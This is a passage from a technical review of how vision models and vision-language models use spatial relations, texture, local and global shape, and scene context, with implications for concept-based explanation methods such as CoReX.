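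*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* traces this information further back, to the vision encoder. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed five models three objects in a row or column and asked which was on a given side of another. Swapping only the tokens covering two objects did not reliably change the answer, but also swapping the strips of background in line with the objects did. The encoder had spread information about the objects' order into apparently empty parts of the image.

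They then removed the order information from the vision encoder. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. Further swaps showed that the language model had built its own version of this information in its middle layers. A backup like this can make a single failed intervention misleading.

Cui and colleagues also tested natural photographs from COCO. They added their position probes' learned directions to every image token, which corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's mistakes and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The edit treats all tokens alike, so it supplies no information about where a particular object is. It probably makes the existing position information easier to use. For these figures, they chose the strength of the edit separately for each question, which favours the method, but the gains persisted when they chose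 it on separate images.

A model can score highly on a test of binding by using a shortcut. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether an image of 50 coloured letters contained a target such as a blue H. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed the position, colour and shape of each letter. Both were nearly perfect on images with one target. When the images contained more targets, only the version that listed the letters remained accurate, even though extra targets should make the search easier. The other version had evidently learned a statistical regularity of images with exactly one target.

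Before this training, the model attended mainly to letters that shared a colour or shape with the target, which could cause binding errors. Listing the letters one by one reduced the interference. Haputhanthri and colleagues found evidence that attention controls the process in Molmo-7B, another model that points to objects in this way. When they replaced the attention map for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to give the second object's coordinates. The same model may therefore bind features reliably when it goes through the objects in turn but not when it answers at once, so an explanation needs to specify which procedure produced the answer.

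### Which relational explanations have support

An explainer mainly needs to know whether changing the internal representation of a relation changes the model's answer. The evidence varies a lot by relation and model.

| Relation or binding | Models | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different colour and shape | CLIP and DINOv2 transformers fine-tuned on the task | Edits to colour, shape or the judgement itself change the answer |
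| Left or right, above or below | Several vision-language models from 2024 onwards | Swapping or steering position information changes the answer |
| Which colour belongs to which shape | Qwen2-VL-7B | Exchanging position IDs changes the colour it names |
| Which colour belongs to which shape | CLIP's ordinary matching score | Probes can read it, but matching is close to chance |
| Which patches belong to one object | DINOv2 | Shuffling the signal harms segmentation, while its role in classification is unknown |
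| How the parts of an object are arranged | Ordinary image classifiers | None of these experiments tests it |

The last row matters most for CoReX and GEPC. For CNNs, the scrambled faces remain the best evidence, but they don't show whether the network compares the parts with each other. A vision-language model that can answer "is the spout left of the handle?" may still classify the teapot without using that relation.

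A direct test on a vision transformer would start with pairs of photographs edited to show the same spout and handle in swapped positions. Researchers could copy activations from one image's run into the other's and check whether the teapot score changes to match the copied arrangement, with activation edits of equal size in random directions as a control. They would need to try several layers and include the background tokens, because the results from Lepori and colleagues and Cui and colleagues show that editing only the objects' own tokens can miss information the model uses. As with the faces, they would also need to shift the whole teapot within the frame to rule out a response to absolute positions.

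## Texture, local shape and whole-object shape

Part names are vague about appearance as well as position. When an explanation lists "bird head", the classifier may have responded to the head's outline, feather pattern or colour. These cues lead to different mistakes. A classifier that relies on colour could fail on a bird photographed at sunset, and one that relies on outline could fail when the bird tucks its head under a wing.

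Texture here means a pattern whose statistics stay roughly the same across a surface, such as fur, brickwork or a shelf packed with bottles. Local shape means contours the size of a part or smaller, such as the hook of a beak. Global shape means the outline of the whole object and the layout of its parts. Researchers separate these three categories differently, which explains much of their disagreement about texture.

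### The cue-conflict test

A common view in the 2010s was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this view by comparing four CNNs with people. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but the comparison was unfair because the CNNs had been trained only on photographs.

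Cue-conflict images have the shape of one class and the texture of another but still look roughly like photographs. They are made with style transfer, which keeps the contents of one image and imposes the surface statistics of a second. In the best-known example, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, assigned a total probability of 99.9% to "Indian elephant", "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

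The full set has 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 objects and 48 textures that all four CNNs had classified correctly on their own. The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number for which it matches the texture. Suppose a network sees 1,200 of these images and names the shape's class for 150, the texture's class for 450 and something else for the remaining 600. Its shape bias is 150/600, or 25%, and the last 600 images have no effect on it.

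People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its shape bias was 81%, so the preference for texture depended at least partly on the training images.

### Classifying from small patches

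ImageNet may simply not require much more than texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that cannot use the arrangement of an image at all. A BagNet computes a vector $f(x_i)$ from each small patch $x_i$, scores each vector separately for every class, and averages the scores:

$$z_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_i)$$

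Here $N$ is the number of patches and $w_c$ holds the learned weights for class $c$. An average does not depend on order, so rearranging the patches would not change the result.

The correct class was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time when it used patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets used some very crude evidence, recognising book jackets mainly by the text on the cover and confusing them with T-shirts and websites that had text. Brendel and Bethge also point out that five loose wheels would give such a model stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one would.

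BagNets show that small patches are enough for ImageNet, but an ordinary CNN might still use more, so Brendel and Bethge tested some ordinary CNNs too. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that destroys the global shape but preserves local statistics. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled images are hard for people to recognise. They also masked several separated patches, one at a time and all together. The separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect in a BagNet, and nearly did in VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction between patches. CoReX's rules about spouts and handles describe a CNN of the same design as VGG-16, so these results are a further reason to doubt that such rules are faithful.

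### Objections to the forced choice

In a cue-conflict image, the texture usually covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background with white and gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the background texture raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did. The shapes were the same in both versions of the test, so a higher shape-bias score need not mean that a network recognises shape better.

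The shape-bias formula does not measure how often a model is right. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model which gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one which gets 80% and 20% right. Shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape for an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture for 21%. With a restricted list of classes, the averages were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

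Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the forced choice between shape and texture, which leaves out colour. A network may also follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on it in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour. In one image, the "texture" applied to a boat is made of chairs. The human results may also be skewed, because participants answered by clicking on icons showing category outlines.

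### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose its category from written names instead of icons.

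The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the same viewer's accuracy on the original images.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
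| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture but nearly three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely heavily on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training, which uses more varied image distortions and longer schedules, more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained when local shape was disrupted. It also made ResNet-50 about as robust as an ordinary vision transformer, so the transformer design may matter less than people often assume. CLIP came closest to the human results.

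In a 224-pixel image, the squares of the 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and those of the 6-by-6 grid about 37. If a bird fills the frame, a 75-pixel square might contain most of its head, while a 37-pixel square might contain an eye or half the beak. ResNet-50 thus seems to rely more on local shape, meaning intact pieces about the size of a part, than on how those pieces are arranged. This gives some support to explaining CNNs, at least older ones, with lists of parts. It also suggests that ResNet-50 uses larger structures than a BagNet does, although the false edges between the shuffled squares may have contributed to its errors.

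### Natural, medical and satellite images

Style transfer needs classes with recognisable shapes and textures, but suppression works on any image. Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 networks in three domains, with five datasets in each. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, they rescaled the results as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after suppression} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

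so that 1 means no loss and 0 means guessing.

On natural photographs, including ones of pets and flowers, disrupting shape reduced the networks' performance by far the most, while smoothing the images or converting them to greyscale had little effect. When two cues were suppressed at once, the networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

The medical results varied more. Removing colour caused a large drop on most of the datasets, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. The exception was chest x-rays, which have no colour to remove. Smoothing caused a moderate drop on tissue and blood cells but almost none on retinas and skin.

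Smoothing satellite and aerial images caused substantial losses on all five datasets. Removing colour also hurt performance, and disrupting shape mattered less than it did for natural photographs. This makes sense, since fields and residential areas are repeating patterns with no fixed outline.

The natural-image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. This difference probably doesn't explain the contrast, because natural-image networks trained from scratch relied on local shape even more. An explanation method developed on photographs of birds may therefore look for the wrong kinds of features in images of skin lesions or wheat fields.

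### Incomplete suppression and a reply

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it. Smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling leaves some shape. The edits can also introduce artefacts, and networks trained with similar distortions may perform better on the edited images for that reason alone.

They measured how much texture and shape each edit left, on a scale where the original image scores 1. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80, while shuffling the 6-by-6 grid left a texture score of 1 and a shape score of 0.18. Because the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture, a network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. The results are good evidence that ResNet-50 needs local shape, but weaker evidence that it needs shape more than texture.

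In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) makes a similar criticism to defend the earlier finding. Kayyam trained small networks on 28-pixel images of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so either cue was enough to solve the task. When Kayyam swapped the textures in the test images, the networks classified by texture and ignored shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the suppression test gave the same result as the conflict test.

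Kayyam attributes the advantage of texture over shape to the architecture of CNNs, especially their small filters and the pooling steps that discard exact positions. But texture alone also beat shape alone in a vision transformer and in a plain network without convolutions. This suggests that something else contributes, perhaps that stripes and dots are easier to learn. The experiment also used only two shapes and two textures, so it is weak evidence about which cue a network uses on photographs.

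The two sides agree more than readers might expect from the titles of their papers. *Position*, which makes the same case, attributes much of the dispute to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that the older CNNs depend mainly on local information. They call a fragment of contour "local shape", while defenders of texture bias don't count it as evidence that a network recognises shape. For an explanation of a bird photograph, "hooked contour near the beak" would be more useful than "local shape" or "texture".

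Another approach is to show a network each cue on its own. Kim and colleagues made clean images for ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, averages $1/r$ over the images, where $r$ is the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 \approx 0.58$. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network can score well on both.

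On this benchmark, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues. However, the shapes and textures come from different classes, so the benchmark can't show which cue a network uses to recognise a strawberry.

### Tests of whole-object shape

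A network can do well on local shape without recognising the whole object. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams, pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The researchers generated the pairs with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step the model worked on both arrangements at once, so the same pieces came to suit both animals.

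Their configural shape score counts a pair only if the network names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x_i') = y_i'\big]$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the two images in a pair, $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the correct animals, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right. With nine animals to choose from, guessing gives 1/81, or 1.2%. Ignoring texture doesn't help, because the two images contain the same texture.

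The benchmark has 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 17 right (23.6%), while one of the same size from SigLIP, which learns from images and captions, got 56 (77.8%). The two had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% and 75.0%. DINOv2 got 44 pairs right and ResNet-50 got 12. BagNets got between one and four, so the joins between neighbouring pieces evidently don't reveal the answer. The best of the 86 networks approached human performance.

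Training on stylised images, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. These networks had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning much about the whole object.

Unfamiliar images may account for part of the gap between models. The anagrams are painted animals on grey backgrounds, and SigLIP's training data are probably much more varied than ImageNet's photographs. A network that recognised only half of the paintings would score about 25% even if it handled arrangement perfectly.

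Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment inside DINOv2. In one layer at a time, they restricted each patch's attention to neighbours at most one or two patches away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the score. Allowing attention only to more distant patches had almost no effect. DINOv2 therefore uses long-range comparisons to recognise the anagrams. A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that high-scoring transformers keep precise information about position into their deeper layers while attention adds context to what each patch represents.

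These are the first results in this report that bear on arrangement in ordinary pretrained classifiers, but they do not support a rule such as "the spout is right of the handle". The pieces of an anagram are squares, not parts, and a piece that forms an ear in one image may form part of a leg in the other. Doshi and colleagues say they do not test how models combine parts.

Some vision transformers also seem to represent more specific properties of shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to separate objects from their backgrounds and tested them on artificial images that isolated convexity, symmetry, parallel contours or being surrounded. It found evidence that several transformers use general shape cues for this task. Parallel contours were also among the relations that Ullman's group needed to interpret minimal images. As with other probes,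 the probe results do not show that a classifier uses the shape information.

A vision model can be good at recognizing shape without being worse at representing texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared three vision transformers and a CNN with people who picked the odd one out among similar textures. The transformers' representations matched human performance well, but the CNN's did not.

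### Vision-language models

Vision-language models rely on shape more than older CNNs do, at least on the cue-conflict images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found shape biases of 52.9% to 73.8% when models chose from a list of classes. CLIP's was about 60%. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on its accuracy. The cue a model uses can therefore depend on how the question is worded, so an explanation of a vision-language model should specify the prompt.

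In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on white silhouettes against a black background. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for 16 models with public weights.

| Images | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 41.4 | 6.2 |
| 20 everyday classes (PASCAL VOC) | 64.2 | 44.9 |
| Thin objects | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| 200 bird species | 10.5 | 0.7 |

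The drops do not establish the "texture bias cliff" that Baranwal and colleagues describe, because a silhouette lacks colour, background and every contour inside the outline, such as an eye or the edge of a wing, as well as texture. The researchers also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels and acknowledge that low resolution may have caused some of the errors. For 137 of the 200 bird species, no model identified the silhouette, but there are no human results for comparison, and many species have nearly the same outline.

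Baranwal and colleagues also tested silhouettes of 1,160 Pokémon, on which the proprietary models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.2% to 23.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65.1% to 53.1%. No model with public weights exceeded 3.1% on the silhouettes. From the models with public weights, they conclude that the failure is architectural and that scale does not fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result makes this hard to believe, and all of these models are now at least a generation old.

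### Cue labels and textures without parts

A vocabulary can record which cue mattered by labelling each part with a cue, such as "head (outline)", "head (feather pattern)" and "head (colour)". With 20 parts and three cues, this takes 60 entries, far fewer than the 1,520 spatial statements for the same parts. Existing methods do little of this. LucidPPN separates out colour, and DisParQ's attributes may contain all three cues, but these attributes are unnamed codes.

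Elhadri and colleagues found that example patches don't show which cue a model uses either. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) tested a prototype network on cue-conflict images and found that the network followed texture 62.8% of the time for familiar shapes and 73.4% for unfamiliar ones. A penalty on texture reduced the rate for familiar shapes to 29.7%.

Researchers could justify a cue label by editing one part at a time. Let $s(x)$ be the class score and $x_{p,k}$ the image with cue $k$ weakened only inside part $p$. The effect of that cue is

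$$\Delta_{p,k} = s(x) - s(x_{p,k})$$

Suppose a classifier gives "blue jay" a score of 0.90. Turning the head grey lowers the score to 0.86, distorting its outline lowers it to 0.80, and smoothing its feathers lowers it to 0.45. If the three edits are about equally strong, the explanation should list "head (feather pattern)". Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that such edits are hard to match in strength. Making the same kind of edit elsewhere in the image would help show whether the classifier was reacting to an artefact of the editing.

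Some textures need their own entries in the concept vocabulary, separate from any part. A zebra has stripes on its head, legs and body. If researchers smooth away the stripes on one part at a time, the score may barely change because the other parts are still striped, and they would wrongly conclude that stripes don't matter. They would need to remove all the stripes at once and report the effect under a separate concept, "striped". Network Dissection already had texture labels of this kind. A wheat field in a satellite image has no parts, so a vocabulary of parts couldn't describe the texture that the classifier probably relies on.

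Neither kind of entry covers global shape. SigLIP can distinguish the wolf from the elephant even when both consist of the same pieces. A list of textures would be identical for both images, so explaining SigLIP's answers would require an entry for the outline of the whole animal or for the relations between its parts.

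## Scene context and evidence outside the object

The wolf and the elephant built from the same pieces stand on plain grey backgrounds, but most photographs also show an object's surroundings. Snow on the ground or a pack of similar animals can help lead a classifier to predict "wolf", but a part vocabulary includes neither. Some methods in earlier sections, including IsoPartFormer, cannot detect the influence of this context because they remove the background first.

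### Four kinds of context

Scene context is everything in the image outside the object being classified. It includes at least four things, each of which needs a different edit to test.

| Context | Example | Edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Background appearance | grass behind a rabbit | replace the grass with sand |
| Co-occurring objects | a monitor and a mouse near a blurred keyboard | paint out the monitor |
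| Expected place and size | a silver hoop that could be a ring or a bracelet | move or rescale the hoop in the same scene |
| Whole-image properties | evening light, motion blur | relight or sharpen the picture |

The keyboard example comes from *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024) use the silver hoop example in *Position: Do Not Explain Vision Models Without Context* to point out that nobody can judge the hoop's size without something familiar beside it.

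The categories of scene context overlap in practice. Swapping a background usually replaces the other objects in the scene too, and it may leave the main object at an odd height or scale. Whole-image properties such as lighting don't fit neatly into the definition of context as evidence outside the object. Evening light falls on a wolf as well as on the snow around it, so if a classifier's score drops when researchers relight the photograph, the cause may be the change in the wolf's own pixels.

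### When context is good evidence

A classifier with a poor view of an object should use the scene, as people do. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible classes, $o$ the object's pixels and $s$ the scene. If the object's appearance depends on the scene only through its class, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid o, s)}{P(B \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a blurred brown shape on a beach. Its pixels are five times as likely if the shape is a cow as if it is a seal, but beach photographs show 50 seals for every cow. The odds of a cow are $5 \times 1/50$, or 1 to 10, so "seal" is the sensible answer. In a sharp photograph, the pixels might be 10,000 times as likely if the shape is a cow. The odds are then 200 to 1 for a cow, and the beach should not change the answer.

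By this standard, a classifier is at fault if it gives the beach more weight than a clear view of a cow. It will also make mistakes if cows are more common on the beaches where people use it than on those in its training data. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, call a correlation spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it and therefore fails to generalise. Whether the beach is good evidence thus depends partly on where people use the classifier, and an explanation of a single prediction cannot show that.

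Some errors also matter more than others. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a lion on a city street, which is so unlikely that a detector can save time by hardly checking for one. This is reasonable on average, but if a lion did escape, people would especially want the detector to report it.

### Swapping and removing backgrounds

Camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, provided an early test. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, so a classifier could learn to associate certain animals with certain backgrounds. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected images from twenty of these cameras, trained classifiers and detectors on a few locations and tested them on others. Performance at the new locations was poor, especially for the classifiers. But a new location changes the lighting as well as the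 background, so the result does not show which of the two the classifiers had relied on. *WildIng* (2026) combines the dataset with photographs from the African savanna to study how well recognition transfers between regions.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones. Guessing would give 11%.

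| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The first network lost 14 points when objects were moved to a different background from the same class. Much of this loss probably comes from the cutting and pasting, so Xiao and colleagues compare the two kinds of composite with each other instead of with the originals. They call the difference the background gap, and it was 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the architectures they tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

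The two networks have the same design, so the training data must account for the difference in their gaps. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the number of classes or images explained it and found no evidence for either. The more accurate ImageNet-trained networks tended to have smaller gaps, although they also did somewhat better on backgrounds alone. A network can therefore use the background well and still classify by the object when the two conflict.

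For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. They searched for the worst case, and a randomly chosen background does much less harm. They also estimate that about 35% of images need their background for a correct answer, counting an image if the classifier gets the original right but fails when the object is on a random background. An image could meet that definition because the new background misled the classifier or the cut edges confused it, even if the object alone would have been enough. The estimate also comes from classifiers trained on the small nine-class dataset. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got only 23.7% of the random-background images wrong, so at most that share could need their backgrounds by this definition.

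Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds reduced the dependence on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points and lowered accuracy on backgrounds alone to about 15%, but it also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Roder and Schweighofer have since automated this approach. Their method uses a second network, trained on a few hundred labelled images, to separate objects from their backgrounds, then fills the holes the objects leave and recombines the objects and backgrounds. They report that it works even when every training image fits the spurious correlation.

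The nine-class benchmark is still useful for explanation research because its images come in matched sets. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) paired composites that show the same object at the same place and scale, so any difference in a network's output within a pair must come from the background.

### Current models on mismatched backgrounds

The older experiments compare a matching background with a mismatched one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead measured how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows. They painted the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted in objects from 918 classes, which allows about 14 million combinations. To decide how well an object of class $i$ suits a background that originally held class $j$, they took the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a classifier's final layer uses for the two classes and computed

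$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

When the distances from ten classifiers are put on a common scale and averaged, a hen is close to other birds, and a holster is close to weapons.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs. The models included CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, so neither newer architectures nor training with captions removes the effect. Given a background with no object, six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one. Traces of the erased objects could have helped the models, although people checked every background by eye.

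Bersch and colleagues found the steady decline when they took distances from image classifiers or from probes trained on ImageNet labels, but not when they used WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, or CLIP's text vectors. "Semantic" in the paper's title is therefore best read as a mismatch between classes that classifiers represent differently, which need not match what people would find out of place. Accuracy fell with distance for most backgrounds but rose for some, more often indoor or other human settings.

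Bersch and colleagues then applied the final classifier of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to each patch token separately. In some misclassified images, many patches supported the right class, which was nearly always a close runner-up. A rule that sometimes promoted the runner-up, depending partly on how tightly its supporting patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. This suggests that the model had useful evidence that its final score did not reflect. The researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images, so its overall gain of 5.7 points would probably be smaller on new ones. Most of the decline with distance, however, came from images in which few patches supported the object's class.

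A concept explanation based on patch tokens could list an object's parts even when the background caused the model's error. Conversely, in the clearest correct answers, patches across most of the picture pointed to the object's class, so some of them must have shown only background.

### Objects that a scene suggests

Vision-language models make a related mistake when they report an object that a scene suggests but does not contain. In a building inspection, for example, a model might report safety equipment because the image shows a corridor that would usually have it. The scene is poor evidence here because the inspection is meant to find the corridors where equipment is missing.

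Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured this tendency by erasing an object from a photograph and leaving its usual companions in place. They asked the model whether the erased object was there, and then asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. A model's reliance on context is

$$R = P(\text{wrong about the erased object}) - P(\text{wrong about the unrelated object})$$

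If a model outputs "yes" for the erased keyboard 40% of the time and for a giraffe 10% of the time, $R$ is 0.3. The subtraction removes a general tendency to output "yes", but not the effect of a leftover shadow or edge of the keyboard, which would raise only the keyboard percentage.

Reliance measured in this way predicted which models reported absent objects in unedited photographs. It also helped in choosing a model for new test sets from two image collections, where the scene was misleading in 80% of the questions. Picking the model with the fewest ordinary errors gave an error rate of 30.4%, and taking reliance into account reduced this to 18.8%. There was no such improvement on a third collection, COCO. Mohammad and Younis tested only open models, many of them small, so the figures do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

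They also measured how much each model relied on misleading text pasted into the image. Models that relied heavily on context did not tend to rely heavily on text, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. A single score for "shortcut use" would hide this difference, so an explanation needs to specify which cue the model relied on.

### Do explanations neglect context?

Tomaszewska and Biecek argue that explanation methods for vision models neglect context, especially spatial context. Heatmaps show where the evidence is, and concept methods show what it is, but neither shows how the objects are arranged. In their simplest example, two images contain the same two triangles at different angles to each other. A network could assign the images to different classes, but a heatmap would highlight both triangles in each. This reasoning is sound, and is the same as for the assembled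 and dismantled bicycles.

Their experiments are less convincing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in a street scene and, as a separate task, to judge the orientation of a simple shape. They then applied five popular heatmap methods to correct predictions. One heatmap from the distance task highlighted the nearest car but did not show that distance mattered, and Tomaszewska and Biecek note that it would look equally plausible as an explanation for telling cars from planes. But a network could judge the distance from the car's size in the picture. In that case the heatmap would have highlighted the right region, and the missing information would be a property of the car itself. Neither task requires the network to compare two objects in the image, so neither tests the kind of relation that the triangles illustrate.

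Tomaszewska and Biecek concede that existing techniques may be enough to find out whether a model uses an object's surroundings. In earlier work on tissue images, they gradually shrank the area around the region of interest and measured how much performance dropped. The background swaps of Xiao and colleagues work on the same principle. Their criticism of existing techniques therefore applies more strongly to spatial relations than to background appearance.

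Some research already answers part of Tomaszewska and Biecek's complaint. They cite a 2020 method that combines heatmap regions with logical rules from Aleph, the rule learner that CoReX also uses. CoReX and GEPC also express spatial relations, so they avoid the neglect that Tomaszewska and Biecek describe, but they have a problem with faithfulness. Tomaszewska and Biecek do not discuss the further difficulty that a concept can be active throughout the background and still depend on the object.

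### A dictionary of DINOv2's concepts

The best examples come from the dictionary of 32,000 concepts that Fel and colleagues extracted from DINOv2 with a sparse autoencoder. Each image has 256 patch tokens, a class token and four register tokens, for a total of 261. The model's designers added the register tokens, which belong to no patch, for processing the image as a whole.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn different concepts from one training run to the next. To prevent this, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. The dictionary is $D = SC$, where $C$ contains 128,000 typical activation vectors from 1.4 million ImageNet images, and each row of $S$ contains non-negative weights that sum to one. Each entry therefore points in a direction close to one that DINOv2 produces.

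DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so Fel and colleagues studied a linear classifier on top of it. If $W$ contains the classifier's weights and the activations $A$ are approximately $ZD$, then

$$A W^\top \approx Z\,(D W^\top)$$

A concept's contribution to a class is its average strength in $Z$ times its entry for that class in $DW^\top$. For example, a concept with an average strength of 0.2 and an entry of 3 contributes 0.6 to the class's score. This calculation uses the classifier's own weights, so it gives better evidence than a probe can that the classifier uses the concept. However, it is exact only for the reconstructed activations.

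The classifier uses the average of all patch tokens, together with the class token. If a rabbit covers 64 of the 256 patches, three-quarters of that average comes from tokens outside the rabbit. Any information those tokens carry about the rabbit also counts towards the class score.

### Concepts for the whole image and for position

Fel and colleagues next examined where each concept tends to be active. For concept $i$ and token position $t$, they averaged its strength over $N$ images:

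$$\omega_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_{n,t,i}$$

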